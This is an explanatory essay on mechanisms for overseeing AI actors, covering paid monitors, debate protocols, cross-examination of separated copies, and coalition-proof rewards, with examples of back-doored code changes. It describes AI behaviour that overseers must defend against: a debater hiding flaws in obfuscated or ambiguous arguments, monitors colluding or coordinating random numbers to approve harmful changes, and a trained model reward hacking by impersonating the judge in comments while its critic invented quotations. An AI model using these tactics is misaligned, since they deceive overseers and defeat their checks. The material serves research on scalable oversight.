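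Suppose the overseer can thoroughly investigate one code change in twenty, chosen at random after the monitors report. A monitor that is sure a change is harmful but gains 100 units from approval will report the harm if a correct report on an investigated change earns more than 2,000 units. This holds whatever the other monitors report, so it is no longer an equilibrium for them all to always report "safe". Investigations can't make monitors notice a flaw that all of them miss, but they show the overseer how often that happens.

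## Debate before a judge who can check small claims

The overseer may lack the resources to investigate a whole code change, but it can check many small facts about the change in a minute or two. In a debate, two AIs have opposed goals: one defends an answer and the other attacks it. They take turns narrowing their disagreement until it rests on a small fact that the overseer can check, and the overseer rewards whichever AI was right.

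Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example about code in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. An actor submits a change, and a monitor claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The actor traces the function step by step to show that the value is right. The monitor disputes a single step, a call to a software library. The actor cites the library's documentation, and the monitor replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The overseer can look up the version without understanding the rest of the change.

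Monitors that care only about reward were no use to an overseer that relied on reports alone, because they ranked outcomes the same way whether the change was safe or harmful. They can be useful in a debate if the judge can check small claims, such as which library version is in use. The version is part of the state, so a claim about it that wins when the change is safe can lose when the change is harmful. The debaters' payoffs then depend on the truth, even if they only want to win.

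Debate also has an advantage over the paid majority vote, in which three monitors could all do well by telling the same lie. If the two debaters' payoffs always add up to the same total, one can gain only at the other's expense. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that each debater's expected payoff is then the same in every Nash equilibrium. So if a truthful actor can always win and a monitor can always defeat a false answer, the actor gives no false answers in any equilibrium. This is full implementation, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues require it, counting a protocol as successful if every equilibrium leads to correct answers on almost all questions. The argument fails if the debaters collude or have large outside stakes, because their payoffs no longer add up to a constant.

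### Proof that a debater can withhold but not fake

Economists call proof of this kind *hard evidence*. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. They pointed out that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden.

Hard evidence can make the overseer's problem easy. Suppose every harmful change fails some test that the monitors can find and the overseer can run, and no safe change fails any such test. Suppose also that all three monitors gain 100 units from any approval. The overseer announces that it will approve the change unless a monitor produces a failing test, and that it will pay 101 units to each monitor that produces one. If the change is harmful, producing the test is a dominant strategy, because it earns 101 units and staying silent earns at most 100. If the change is safe, there is no failing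 test to produce. The rule achieves full implementation even though no monitor minds harmful changes.

Without evidence, no mechanism could do this. Maskin's proof that monotonicity is necessary takes the messages that form an equilibrium in one state and reuses them in another. Evidence can block that step. All three monitors stay silent about a safe change, but silence is not an equilibrium when the change is harmful, because the monitors can then send a message that was unavailable when the change was safe. In separate papers from 2012, Elchanan Ben-Porath and Barton Lipman, and Navin Kartik and Olivier Tercieux, examined which targets mechanisms can achieve with evidence. Kartik and Tercieux replaced Maskin's condition with a weaker one that accounts for what participants can prove in each state.

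Designing a rule is harder when no single piece of evidence is conclusive and the overseer can't check every piece. Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein studied this problem in 2001, and their example is easy to apply to code. Suppose a code change has five properties, each of which counts for or against approval. The overseer wants to approve the change if at least three count in favour, but has time to check only two.

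With a single advocate for approval, the overseer could ask for two favourable properties and approve if both are among properties 1, 2 and 3, or if they are properties 4 and 5. Any change with at least three favourable properties has such a pair. Four of the ten combinations with exactly two favourable properties also pass, so the overseer wrongly approves four of the 32 possible combinations.

Now let the advocate cite one favourable property and an opponent reply with one unfavourable property. The overseer accepts only certain replies:

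| Property the advocate cites | Properties that count as a reply |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 or 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 or 5 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 |

If the opponent has no valid reply, the overseer approves. The overseer now makes three mistakes. It wrongly approves a change whose only favourable properties are 1 and 2, or one whose only favourable properties are 3 and 4, and it wrongly blocks one whose only favourable properties are 1, 3 and 5. It still checks only two properties. Although all five matter equally to the decision, the rule works better because a given reply counts against some arguments and not others.

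### Choosing the winner

*Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) shows how much an overseer can gain from such apparently arbitrary rules. In its example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises have usually coincided with higher or lower productivity. Of 40 relevant cases, 32 support one side and 8 the other. Two economists argue opposite sides, and each must submit four supporting cases, which the politician verifies. Both can do this, so the politician cannot tell who is right from the fact that each found four cases.

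But the economist with 32 cases can choose from 35,960 sets of four, and the other from only 70. The politician can exploit this by publishing a random ranking of every set that each side might submit, and then favouring whichever economist submits the higher-ranked set. Each economist's best strategy is to submit its highest-ranked set, whatever the other does. The side with less evidence wins with probability

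70 / (70 + 35,960) ≈ 0.2%.

If each economist submitted a single case instead, the same calculation would give 8/40, or 20%.

The politician can do even better if the economists know each other's evidence. The politician marks about 0.45% of the possible sets at random, and a marked set beats an unmarked one. For every pair of marked sets, a coin toss made in advance decides which side wins. The economist with more evidence has on average about 162 marked sets and the other has 0.3, so the first almost certainly has a marked set that beats every set the other can submit. The politician picks the right economist at least 99.99% of the time.

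Suppose the right side has at least r times as many possible arguments as the wrong side. Heckett and Conitzer prove that if the debaters know each other's options, the smallest achievable error falls faster than any power of 1/r as r grows. If the debaters don't know each other's options, the ranking rule errs at most 1/(r + 1) of the time, and in some cases no rule can err less than 1/(2r) of the time.

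Finding the best rule is hard. Even deciding whether a perfect one exists is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time. The overseer can't simplify the search by considering only rules under which participants report fully and honestly, because the revelation principle can fail when the state limits what participants can say. The best rule may also need random verdicts. In one of Heckett and Conitzer's examples, a rule that sometimes decides by coin toss errs 5% of the time, while every rule that always names a definite winner errs at least 5.6% of the time.

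These rules measure which side has more evidence to choose from, and that side is not always right. If an otherwise excellent code change contained a one-line back door, the actor could make thousands of true points in favour of the change, and the monitor could make only one against it.

### The original protocol and its power

In the protocol of Irving and colleagues, two agents each answer a question. They then take turns making short statements, and a human decides which agent said the most useful true things. Each agent tries to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues present as something to test in each setting.

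Counting prime numbers illustrates the idea. There are 168 primes below 1,000. Suppose Alice says there are 170. She must also say how many lie below 500, and if she correctly says 95, she is committed to 75 in the upper half, where there are 73. Bob disputes the upper half, and Alice has to split her claim again. After about ten steps they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. Otherwise the judge only has to add and subtract. For numbers of up to 100 binary digits, about 100 steps would be enough, although no judge could go through the numbers one by one.

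Complexity theory gives a measure of how far this extends. A judge working alone in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows only as a power of the question's length, can answer the questions in the class P. A judge that checks a solution somebody else has found can handle the class NP. Irving and colleagues prove that debate reaches PSPACE, the class of questions a computer can answer with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in games of limited length, such as Go with a limit on the number of turns. Every question in PSPACE has the form

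∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

which reads "there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, for which H is true". Alice chooses the moves marked ∃ and tries to make H true. Bob chooses the moves marked ∀ and tries to make it false. The judge only has to work out H at the end. If the statement is true, Alice has a strategy that always wins, and if it is false, Bob has one.

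In a small experiment, the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from a few pixels. When two agents argued for different digits and chose which pixels to reveal, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

The judge also needs to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation of s steps, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads Bob's choice, the disputed result and its two inputs, for a total of log₂(s) + 3 bits. For a computation of about a million steps, the judge reads 23 bits.

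### Obfuscated arguments

All these results assume that Bob can find the error. He always can with unlimited computing power, but real AIs have limits that a dishonest debater can exploit.

Suppose the question is whether a certain 600-digit number is prime, and it is in fact the product of two large primes. Both debaters can run a fast test showing that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice says it is prime. She divides the numbers between 1 and the number in question into ten ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but can only guess which. If Alice divides the range he picks into ten, then does the same with his next pick, and only one claim is false each time, Bob guesses correctly all three times in about one in 1,000 debates.

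*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that people could construct arguments of this kind about ordinary questions. The debates were between humans, and many were about physics, such as how a ball on a string would move. To defend a wrong answer, a debater picks a substantial-sounding claim that would be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After enough repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has accumulated several false claims to build on. At the early branches, an opponent can't tell which half of the argument contains the mistake.

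The judge can't simply distrust long and complicated arguments, because honest ones can look the same as dishonest ones. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably sound, the other says it probably contains an error somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is correct. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the prime number example would cause trouble in practice, since an honest debater could explain to the judge why factors are hard to find. They couldn't find a similar solution for the physics questions. They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would be wrong only if it had many flaws.

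The monitor has a winning strategy but may not be able to compute it. A dishonest actor and a monitor that guesses at random may then settle into a stable pattern in which the actor usually wins, even though the mechanism has no such equilibrium when the players have unlimited computing power.

One solution is to make the actor write out its whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) proves that, under this protocol, the debater with the correct answer expects a higher payoff than its opponent even if restricted to efficient strategies. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in their paper on prover-estimator debate that an actor defending a code change would have to document how and why every piece of it works. Debate was originally attractive largely because the debaters could skip almost all of the argument, and this solution removes that advantage.

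### Asking the monitor for probabilities

Prover-estimator debate, introduced in 2025, keeps the short debate but no longer requires the monitor to locate the error. The actor, or *prover*, divides its claim into subclaims. The monitor, or *estimator*, estimates the probability that each one is true. The prover then chooses a subclaim and challenges its probability as too high or too low. They repeat this for d rounds, and human judgement settles the last subclaim.

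Suppose exactly one of q subclaims is false and neither AI knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 1/q of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimator is wrong by only 1/q. If the prover hides a flaw again in the next round, the estimator is wrong by about 1/q². The prover's reward is proportional to the estimator's error, so the prover gains almost nothing by hiding a flaw that it can't find itself.

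The prover also receives rewards for catching the estimator in an inconsistency. Suppose the estimator gave a claim probability p, and the prover then divided that claim into subclaims. The overseer draws true-or-false answers for the subclaims at random, using the estimator's new probabilities, and works out whether the original claim would follow. With v = 1 if it follows and v = 0 if it doesn't, the prover receives

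ρ^(−k) × a × (v − p)

and the estimator loses the same amount. Here a is 1 if the prover said that p was too low, −1 if it said that p was too high and 0 if it accepted p. The rounds count down from k = d to k = 0, so the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each time. This lets an honest prover recover its earlier losses once the estimator contradicts itself or loses to the human's verdict.

The number ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to small errors. If each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, then the main claim's answer must change with probability at most ρε. Without this limit, an estimator could make a true conclusion look doubtful by slightly understating the probabilities of many subclaims.

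Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main results. If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its argument meets the sensitivity condition, honesty earns it an expected reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator. And for any strategy the prover might use, some estimator with not much more computing power can hold its average reward to

Pr(the prover's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

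where η can be as small as the overseer likes. (A version published in July 2026 corrects a mistake in the original definition of sensitivity.) A smaller η requires more computing power, and so does a larger number of subclaims. The cost contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion when the prover uses ten subclaims per round.

This guarantees that the prover answers almost all questions correctly in every *Stackelberg equilibrium* where it leads. In these equilibria, the leader commits to a strategy first and the other player responds to it. The estimator has to be the follower because the proof constructs the estimator's strategy based on the prover's. In training, the estimator would therefore have to keep adapting as the prover changed.

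The guarantee also holds only on average across questions. If one code change in 1,000 is harmful, an actor that calls every change safe is right 99.9% of the time, which satisfies a guarantee of 99% correct answers. To catch rare sabotage, an overseer needs high accuracy on harmful changes in particular.

### Making honesty a dominant strategy

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol that removes both of these weaknesses. Alice divides her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and she loses if he is right. If he doesn't object, he picks one subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that subclaim. A human judges the last subclaim.

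In their example, a claim is true if most of the papers on a subject support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at least one sixth of all the papers must be papers that she has wrongly counted as support. Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random. His chance of picking a false one is at least

(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

If Alice defends that paper with another argument of the same kind, her opponent again has a 1/4 chance. Over three levels, he reaches a claim that the human can identify as false with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64.

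Bob's chances are much worse if Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support her, because a single false one would overturn the majority.

| | 66 of 99 papers | 50 of 99 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting papers that must be false if the claim is | At least 17 | At least 1 |
| Bob's chance of picking a false one | About 1/4 | 1/50 |
| His chance over three levels | About 1/64 | 1/125,000 |

The protocol therefore makes Alice lose if her argument is this delicate. Bob can check this without knowing which papers are false. He gives each subclaim i a weight t_i, so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of the weights is the argument's *fractional block sensitivity*, ρ. Bob then picks subclaim i with probability t_i/ρ, so if the errors do change the conclusion, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false subclaim.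 With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50.

An honest Alice with a sufficiently robust argument always wins, whatever Bob does. If Alice's answer is wrong, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of catching her in each debate, whatever she does, and repeating the debate makes it almost certain that he will. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both on every individual question. With ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), about 190 debates give Bob a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer. If each claim rests on 99 others, the full argument contains nearly a million claims at the lowest level.

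Repeating the debate matters if the debater has an outside stake. Suppose a debater gains 100 units if its change is approved, and has a robust argument that the change is harmful. If it tells the truth, it wins and receives the reward R. If it lies, it has up to a 63/64 chance of winning and receiving R + 100. With a single debate, the overseer has to offer more than 6,300 units to make honesty the better choice. If the debater has to win all 190 debates to receive the reward, a little over 5 units is enough.

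Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that it can ask for judgements but can't examine how people reach them. Suppose every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ and the claims at the lowest level are all different. To be wrong with probability at most ε, an honest Bob and the judge need at least

(1 − 2ε)ρ^d

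human judgements between them. With ρ = 4, three levels and a 5% error rate, that is 58. This doesn't rule out a better protocol that exploits Alice's own computing limits or knows something about how human judgement works.

Many arguments that code is safe are very sensitive to errors in individual subclaims. If a change is safe only when all 50 of its functions are free of back doors, one false subclaim overturns the conclusion, and ρ is 50. An overseer that allowed only ρ = 4 would reject this argument even if every part of it were true. A claim that function 17 contains a back door doesn't have this problem, because it depends on a single subclaim. So the protocol works well for proving that a change is harmful, but an actor with a safe change needs overlapping evidence, such as a set of tests that would still be convincing if a few were flawed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using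 machine-checked proofs for the parts of an argument that need to be exact and debate for the rest.

### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

An equilibrium is useful to an overseer only if training leads the AIs to it. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train language models with prover-estimator debate and concluded that its incentives did not translate into behaviour the models could learn.

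The experiment started with two copies of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and questions about long passages of text. GPT-5-mini and Gemini Flash 2.0 stood in for the human judge. In each of up to 100 iterations, the estimator learned from the judge's verdicts on subclaims, and every fifth iteration the prover learned from its rewards. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% without a clear upward trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

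Guan and Hou's abstract describes agents that "converge to degenerate strategies", but their measurements suggest that the prover hardly learned anything. Training barely changed its behaviour, as one would expect if it had never begun to move towards any equilibrium. The prover had only about 20 updates in the main run. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, its subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could see the passage. Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural, but they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates as likely causes. They did not test deliberately obfuscated arguments.

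A much larger experiment had better results. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a weaker, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the comparison runs, the model only had to convince this judge. In the debate runs, the model played both Alice, who solved each problem, and Bob, a critic who saw her solution and argued that it was wrong. The judge voted eight times. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the rest. A third set of runs rewarded correct answers directly. In the other two sets, Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only to measure the results.

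| What the model trained on | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdict and training on the truth. Without a critic, the model's rewards kept rising after its accuracy peaked and began to fall, a problem known as *reward hacking*. Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and was doing so in almost every answer by 60% of the way through training. The judge's reasoning shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge's verdicts remained about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability matters more than the narrower gap, because an overseer that doesn't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

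The two experiments differ in more than size. Kenton and colleagues used models that could already do much of the task and improved quickly, and averaging eight votes made the reward less noisy. In their simpler game, Bob made one objection to a complete solution, and nobody had to break a claim into coherent subclaims over several rounds. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems alone, slightly more than the model could before training. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that an opponent makes a weak judge harder to fool, but it does not test the recursive protocols and their guarantees.

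When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further, by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic alone gave less protection. Letting Alice reply to Bob restored most of that protection, and accuracy nearly matched that of the stronger judge with a critic. Preliminary runs with a critic that did not train alongside Alice did no better than runs without a critic.

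The protection depended on limiting the length of Bob's critiques. Without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they could also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error. According to Kenton and colleagues, a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also made the model's answers more accurate, but its critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections.

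Even when Alice's answers improved, Bob did not become honest. In one version, Kenton and colleagues told him to confirm correct solutions, but he still learned to quibble with them, and with the weaker judge he invented quotations. He did this because he gets no reward for conceding when Alice is right, so he loses nothing by making up an objection. An overseer could reward him for conceding when Alice is right only if it knew when she was right. If it rewarded every concession, the debaters' payoffs would no longer add up to a constant, and Bob might do best by always agreeing with her.

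## Cross-examination and the separation of copies

A debater can also win by keeping its claims vague. Suppose the actor defends a harmful code change with two claims:

1. The new filter checks every request.
2. If the filter checks every request, the change is safe.

"Request" could mean only requests from outside the company, or also those from the company's own tools. The filter checks only outside requests, and the change contains a back door that opens through an internal tool.

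| What "request" means | Claim 1 | Claim 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside requests only | True | False |
| Outside and internal requests | False | True |

If the monitor attacks claim 1, the actor replies that it meant outside requests, and if the monitor attacks claim 2, that it meant all requests. Either way, a judge who looks only at the disputed claim sees the actor defend something true.

Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem in their physics debates and in 2020 proposed *cross-examination* as a remedy. The monitor may question a second copy of the actor, which has seen the debate up to the two claims but nothing later. The monitor asks this copy whether "request" includes internal requests. The copy doesn't know which claim the monitor will attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it says yes, the monitor attacks claim 1, and if it says no, claim 2. If the actor then switches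 to the other meaning, the monitor shows the judge the copy's answer.

In an example this small, the monitor could ask the actor for a definition before choosing its target. That stops working when an argument depends on more details than the judge has time to read. Under cross-examination, the actor has to settle all those details at the start, but nobody has to write them down. The questioning takes the judge's time only when the monitor quotes from it.

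Two honest copies might answer an obscure question differently, so a dishonest monitor could look for contradictions that don't matter. Barnes and Christiano also suspected that the game has no equilibrium. Each debater benefits from being unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model, but also from having its own copies agree with one another. Copies that randomize independently will often disagree. Giving each side's copies a shared list of random numbers beforehand should fix this, because they could then act as a single player. In a finite zero-sum game, the minimax theorem would again guarantee an equilibrium.

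### Two provers who cannot talk to each other

The theory behind cross-examination is older than AI debate. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) studies a *verifier* with limited time who questions two *provers* with unlimited computing power and trusts neither. The paper compares the provers to two suspects whom police question in separate rooms. The suspects may have spent a long time preparing a joint alibi, but they can't predict the questions or talk to each other once questioning starts.

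A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the actor claims that a program's four modules can run on three servers without any two conflicting modules sharing a server. This is impossible, because all four modules conflict with one another. The overseer questions two copies of the actor. It picks a module at random for each copy and asks which server that module runs on. The two answers must match if the copies were asked about the same module and differ if they were not.

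Whatever plan the copies made beforehand, at least two of the 16 equally likely pairs of questions expose them. The first copy's plan must put two modules, say A and B, on the same server. If the second copy also puts A on that server, its answer about A clashes with the first copy's answer about B. If it puts A anywhere else, its answer clashes with the first copy's answer about A. By the same reasoning, its answer about B also clashes with one of the first copy's answers. The copies therefore pass one round with probability at most 7/8, and pass 35 rounds less than 1% of the time.

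If the copies can exchange messages after hearing their questions, they can always pass by naming the same server when they got the same module and different servers when they didn't. A single copy that heard both questions could do the same. The test works only because each copy has to answer without knowing the other's question.

Honest copies also need a plan made in advance, so an overseer has no reason to forbid one. If only three of the modules conflicted, several arrangements would be valid, and two honest copies that chose separately could contradict each other.

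### From PSPACE to NEXP

When a verifier asks random questions, a single prover can convince it of any true answer to a problem in PSPACE, the class that ordinary debate also reaches. Feigenbaum (1998) writes in *Games, Complexity Classes, and Approximation Algorithms* that PSPACE corresponds very robustly to games of reasonable length in which both players see every move.

NEXP is the class of questions for which a "yes" has a proof that may be exponentially long. A computer with exponential time could check the proof, but the verifier couldn't read it. The question about servers belongs to this class if there are 2¹⁰⁰ modules and a short program determines which ones conflict. The proof would be a table assigning each module to a server, and no computer could store it.

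In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that two provers who cannot communicate can convince a verifier of "yes" answers to exactly the questions in NEXP. Some of these questions are provably too hard for any computer to answer in a reasonable time. Most theorists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE, according to Fortnow, Rompel and Sipser in *On the Power of Multi-Prover Interactive Protocols*.

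Fortnow and colleagues explain the extra power by proving that separated provers are equivalent to a fixed table of answers, completed before the verifier asks anything. A lone prover can adapt each answer to the earlier questions, which lets it keep a false story consistent. To prevent this, the verifier asks one prover all its questions, then asks the other prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so its answers amount to a fixed table. If the first prover departs from that table on even one of 100 questions, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of noticing, and repeating the procedure can make detection almost certain.

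Random checks alone would not be enough for 2¹⁰⁰ modules, because the verifier would almost never pick the few pairs that break the rules. Babai and colleagues therefore have the provers encode the table as the values of a low-degree polynomial. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small share of points, so changing one entry in the table changes almost all of the encoded values. The verifier must also check that the provers are using a low-degree polynomial, and much of the proof is about this check.

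If the provers can communicate while the verifier questions them, they become in effect a single prover, and the verifier can again reach only PSPACE. Babai and colleagues note that the provers may talk between rounds, because the chance of catching them in the next round is the same whatever they said before it. But the overseer shouldn't send all 35 pairs of questions about the servers at once, because each copy could then see all 35 of its questions before answering any, and the copies might pass more often than the calculation above suggests. Fortnow and colleagues assumed in an earlier version of their paper that simultaneous tests work independently, but later found that this was wrong.

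Barnes and Christiano showed that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Theorists had already described NEXP as a game between two allies who cannot communicate and an opponent who talks to both. In a cross-examined debate, the actor and its copy are the allies and the monitor is the opponent.

### When the answer depends on human judgement

The polynomial method needs an exact formula for what counts as a correct answer. No such formula exists for whether a human reviewer would find a piece of code suspicious, so human judgement is a black box here too. Fortnow and colleagues constructed a black box for which even separated provers cannot convince a verifier of some fairly simple facts, such as that the box contains every string of a certain length.

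*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids this obstacle by making the provers compete. If people always gave the same judgement on the same question, the actor could write out all its reasoning and the judge could check only the step that the monitor disputes. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols for the same kind of problem with a single prover and no opponent.)

In practice people disagree, so the paper also gives a protocol in which each human judgement has some probability of being "yes". In its example, a researcher reviews studies of caffeine and learning, and one step asks whether a certain study has a clear flaw. For the code change, suppose the actor is following a written plan for a safety review, and one step asks whether a reviewer would find a function's error handling adequate. The actor claims that this plan would give the verdict "safe" at least two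 thirds of the time, and the monitor disputes this. They go through the plan one step at a time:

1. The actor estimates the probability that a human would answer "yes" at this step, given the earlier answers that the step depends on. Suppose it says 75%.
2. The actor asks a separate copy of the monitor for a random number between 0 and 1, and the monitor asks a separate copy of the actor for another. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.71 give 0.33.
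3. If the result is no higher than the estimate, the answer to this step is "yes". Otherwise it is "no". Here 0.33 is below 0.75, so the answer is "yes".
4. The monitor makes its own estimate. If the actor's estimate is too far from it, the monitor may abort the debate. If not, they move on to the next step.
5. If the monitor aborts, the judge puts this one question to many people. If the share who say "yes" is close enough to 75%, the actor wins. If not, the monitor wins.

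If the monitor never aborts, the answer to the last step is the verdict.

The random numbers prevent either debater from choosing the answers. An actor that drew the numbers itself could give accurate estimates and still answer "yes" at every step. When two numbers are added and the whole-number part is dropped, the result is evenly spread between 0 and 1 as long as one of them is random and the other doesn't depend on it. An honest debater therefore needs to trust only its own copy. But if the actor's copy learned that the monitor's copy had given 0.62, it could give 0.39, which makes the result 0.01 and almost guarantees a "yes".

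### What the protocol guarantees

If the plan would output "safe" more than two thirds of the time, an honest actor wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever the monitor does. If it would output "safe" less than one third of the time, an honest monitor limits the actor's chance of winning to 2/5, whatever the actor does. Both guarantees hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. The honest side needs not much more computing power than it takes to carry out the plan, plus enough repetition to estimate each probability. Running the debate about 100 times and taking the majority verdict cuts the chance of error to about 2%. If the plan would output "safe" between one third and two thirds of the time, there is no guarantee.

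The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the plan, but it depends on how sensitive the plan is to small errors. A plan is *K-Lipschitz* if shifting the probability of every human answer by at most a small amount ε changes the probability of the final verdict by less than Kε. If K is large, many errors too small to detect could add up to a different verdict, as in prover-estimator debate. The number of human answers the judge needs is proportional to K². For a plan with a million steps, the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below 1,000.

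The proof also requires the judge to detect very small errors, about a sixth of a percentage point even when K = 1. At that precision, the published formula requires some 20 million human answers to the disputed question. If a change is safe only when all 50 of its functions are, K can be as high as 50, which multiplies that number by 2,500. The theorem is therefore mainly a result about how the required number of human answers grows. An overseer with a few hundred raters could catch an actor that said 75% when the truth was 50%, but it wouldn't have the theorem's guarantee.

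The protocol allows for disagreement among people but not for mistakes that most of them share. If most reviewers would miss a back door, an honest actor has to predict that they will miss it. The paper leaves open what happens when human judgement is wrong on some questions. The guarantee also covers only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a correct verdict does not determine what else a debate's transcript conveys.

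Cross-examination alone doesn't help against obfuscated arguments, because if a debater can't locate the flaw in its own argument, neither can its copy. Prover-estimator debate deals with such arguments but gives up counterarguments and cross-examination. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists restoring them as an open problem, along with the question of whether techniques from multi-prover proofs could help. It describes all existing debate protocols as insufficient in some way.

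### What separation rules out

Separating two AIs is easier than separating two people. The overseer can run the same model twice and hide the later part of the debate from the second copy. The overseer also has to prevent the copies from sharing files or memory during questioning. The timing of messages could also carry information, so Babai and colleagues fix the order and time of every message in advance.

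In implementation theory's terms, a copy's strategy specifies an answer for every series of questions it might receive. Separation means that this answer can't depend on what the overseer asks another copy. The copies can still choose their strategies together beforehand, and Ben-Or and colleagues even give their provers a shared list of random numbers. The overseer should therefore assume that the copies have a plan, and choose questions they can't predict.

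The proofs for separated copies cover every joint plan that one side's copies could make, so they hold whether or not identical copies can deviate alone. In this respect, the guarantees are stronger than those of a Nash equilibrium.

The two kinds of protocol differ in what they require of the other AIs:

| | Two-prover proof | Doubly-efficient debate |
|---|---|---|
| Can one side's copies agree on a plan beforehand? | Yes | Yes |
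| Can copies exchange messages during questioning? | No | No |
| Can all the AIs share the same goal? | Yes | No, one side must oppose the other |
| Does it cover questions that depend on human judgement? | Not in general | Yes |

In a two-prover proof, the verifier asks the questions itself, so it doesn't matter if both provers want to deceive it. But in a debate, the overseer relies on the monitor to find the wrong step. If the monitor also gains when the change goes through, it can never abort, and then no human checks an estimate.

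A monitor that shares the actor's goal could also help the actor by coordinating the random numbers. The monitor's copy and the actor's copy could follow a plan to supply numbers that always produce a "yes". The judge's check would miss this because it compares only the actor's estimates with human opinion, and those estimates could all be accurate. The overseer can prevent this by supplying the random numbers itself, as a machine-checked version of the proof does, but the overseer would still depend on the monitor to object to false estimates.

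## What coalitions can undo, and collusion-proof rewards

In a Nash equilibrium, no participant can gain by changing strategy alone. But three monitors that can talk to each other, or that reason alike, may change strategy together. In the paid majority vote, no monitor gains by abandoning an honest consensus on its own, but if all three profit from approvals, they gain by abandoning it together.

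### Strong and coalition-proof equilibrium

Robert Aumann called a set of strategies a *strong equilibrium* if no group of participants can change its strategies together and make every member better off. This requirement excludes the honest consensus just described, but it can also exclude bad equilibria. Suppose all three monitors would prefer to block harmful changes. Then "always say safe" is a Nash equilibrium of the paid vote but not a strong one, because the monitors can switch to the truth together, keep their rewards and block the harmful changes.

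A strong equilibrium must withstand every possible agreement to deviate, even one that its members would immediately break. In 1987 Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston proposed *coalition-proof equilibrium*, which must withstand only agreements that are themselves stable. An agreement is stable if no smaller group within the coalition would gain by breaking it through a further agreement that is also stable in this sense. With two participants, a Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof if no other Nash equilibrium makes both of them better off. An overseer should therefore use the strong test if the AIs can bind one another to an agreement, and can use the coalition-proof test otherwise.

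### Which targets survive

Maskin (1978), in *Implementation and Strong Nash Equilibrium*, asked which targets a mechanism can fully implement when groups can deviate. Monotonicity is still necessary, for the same reason as before. But if there are at least three outcomes and participants may rank them in any way, no mechanism can fully implement a target that satisfies no veto power, a condition that helped to guarantee implementation under Nash equilibrium.

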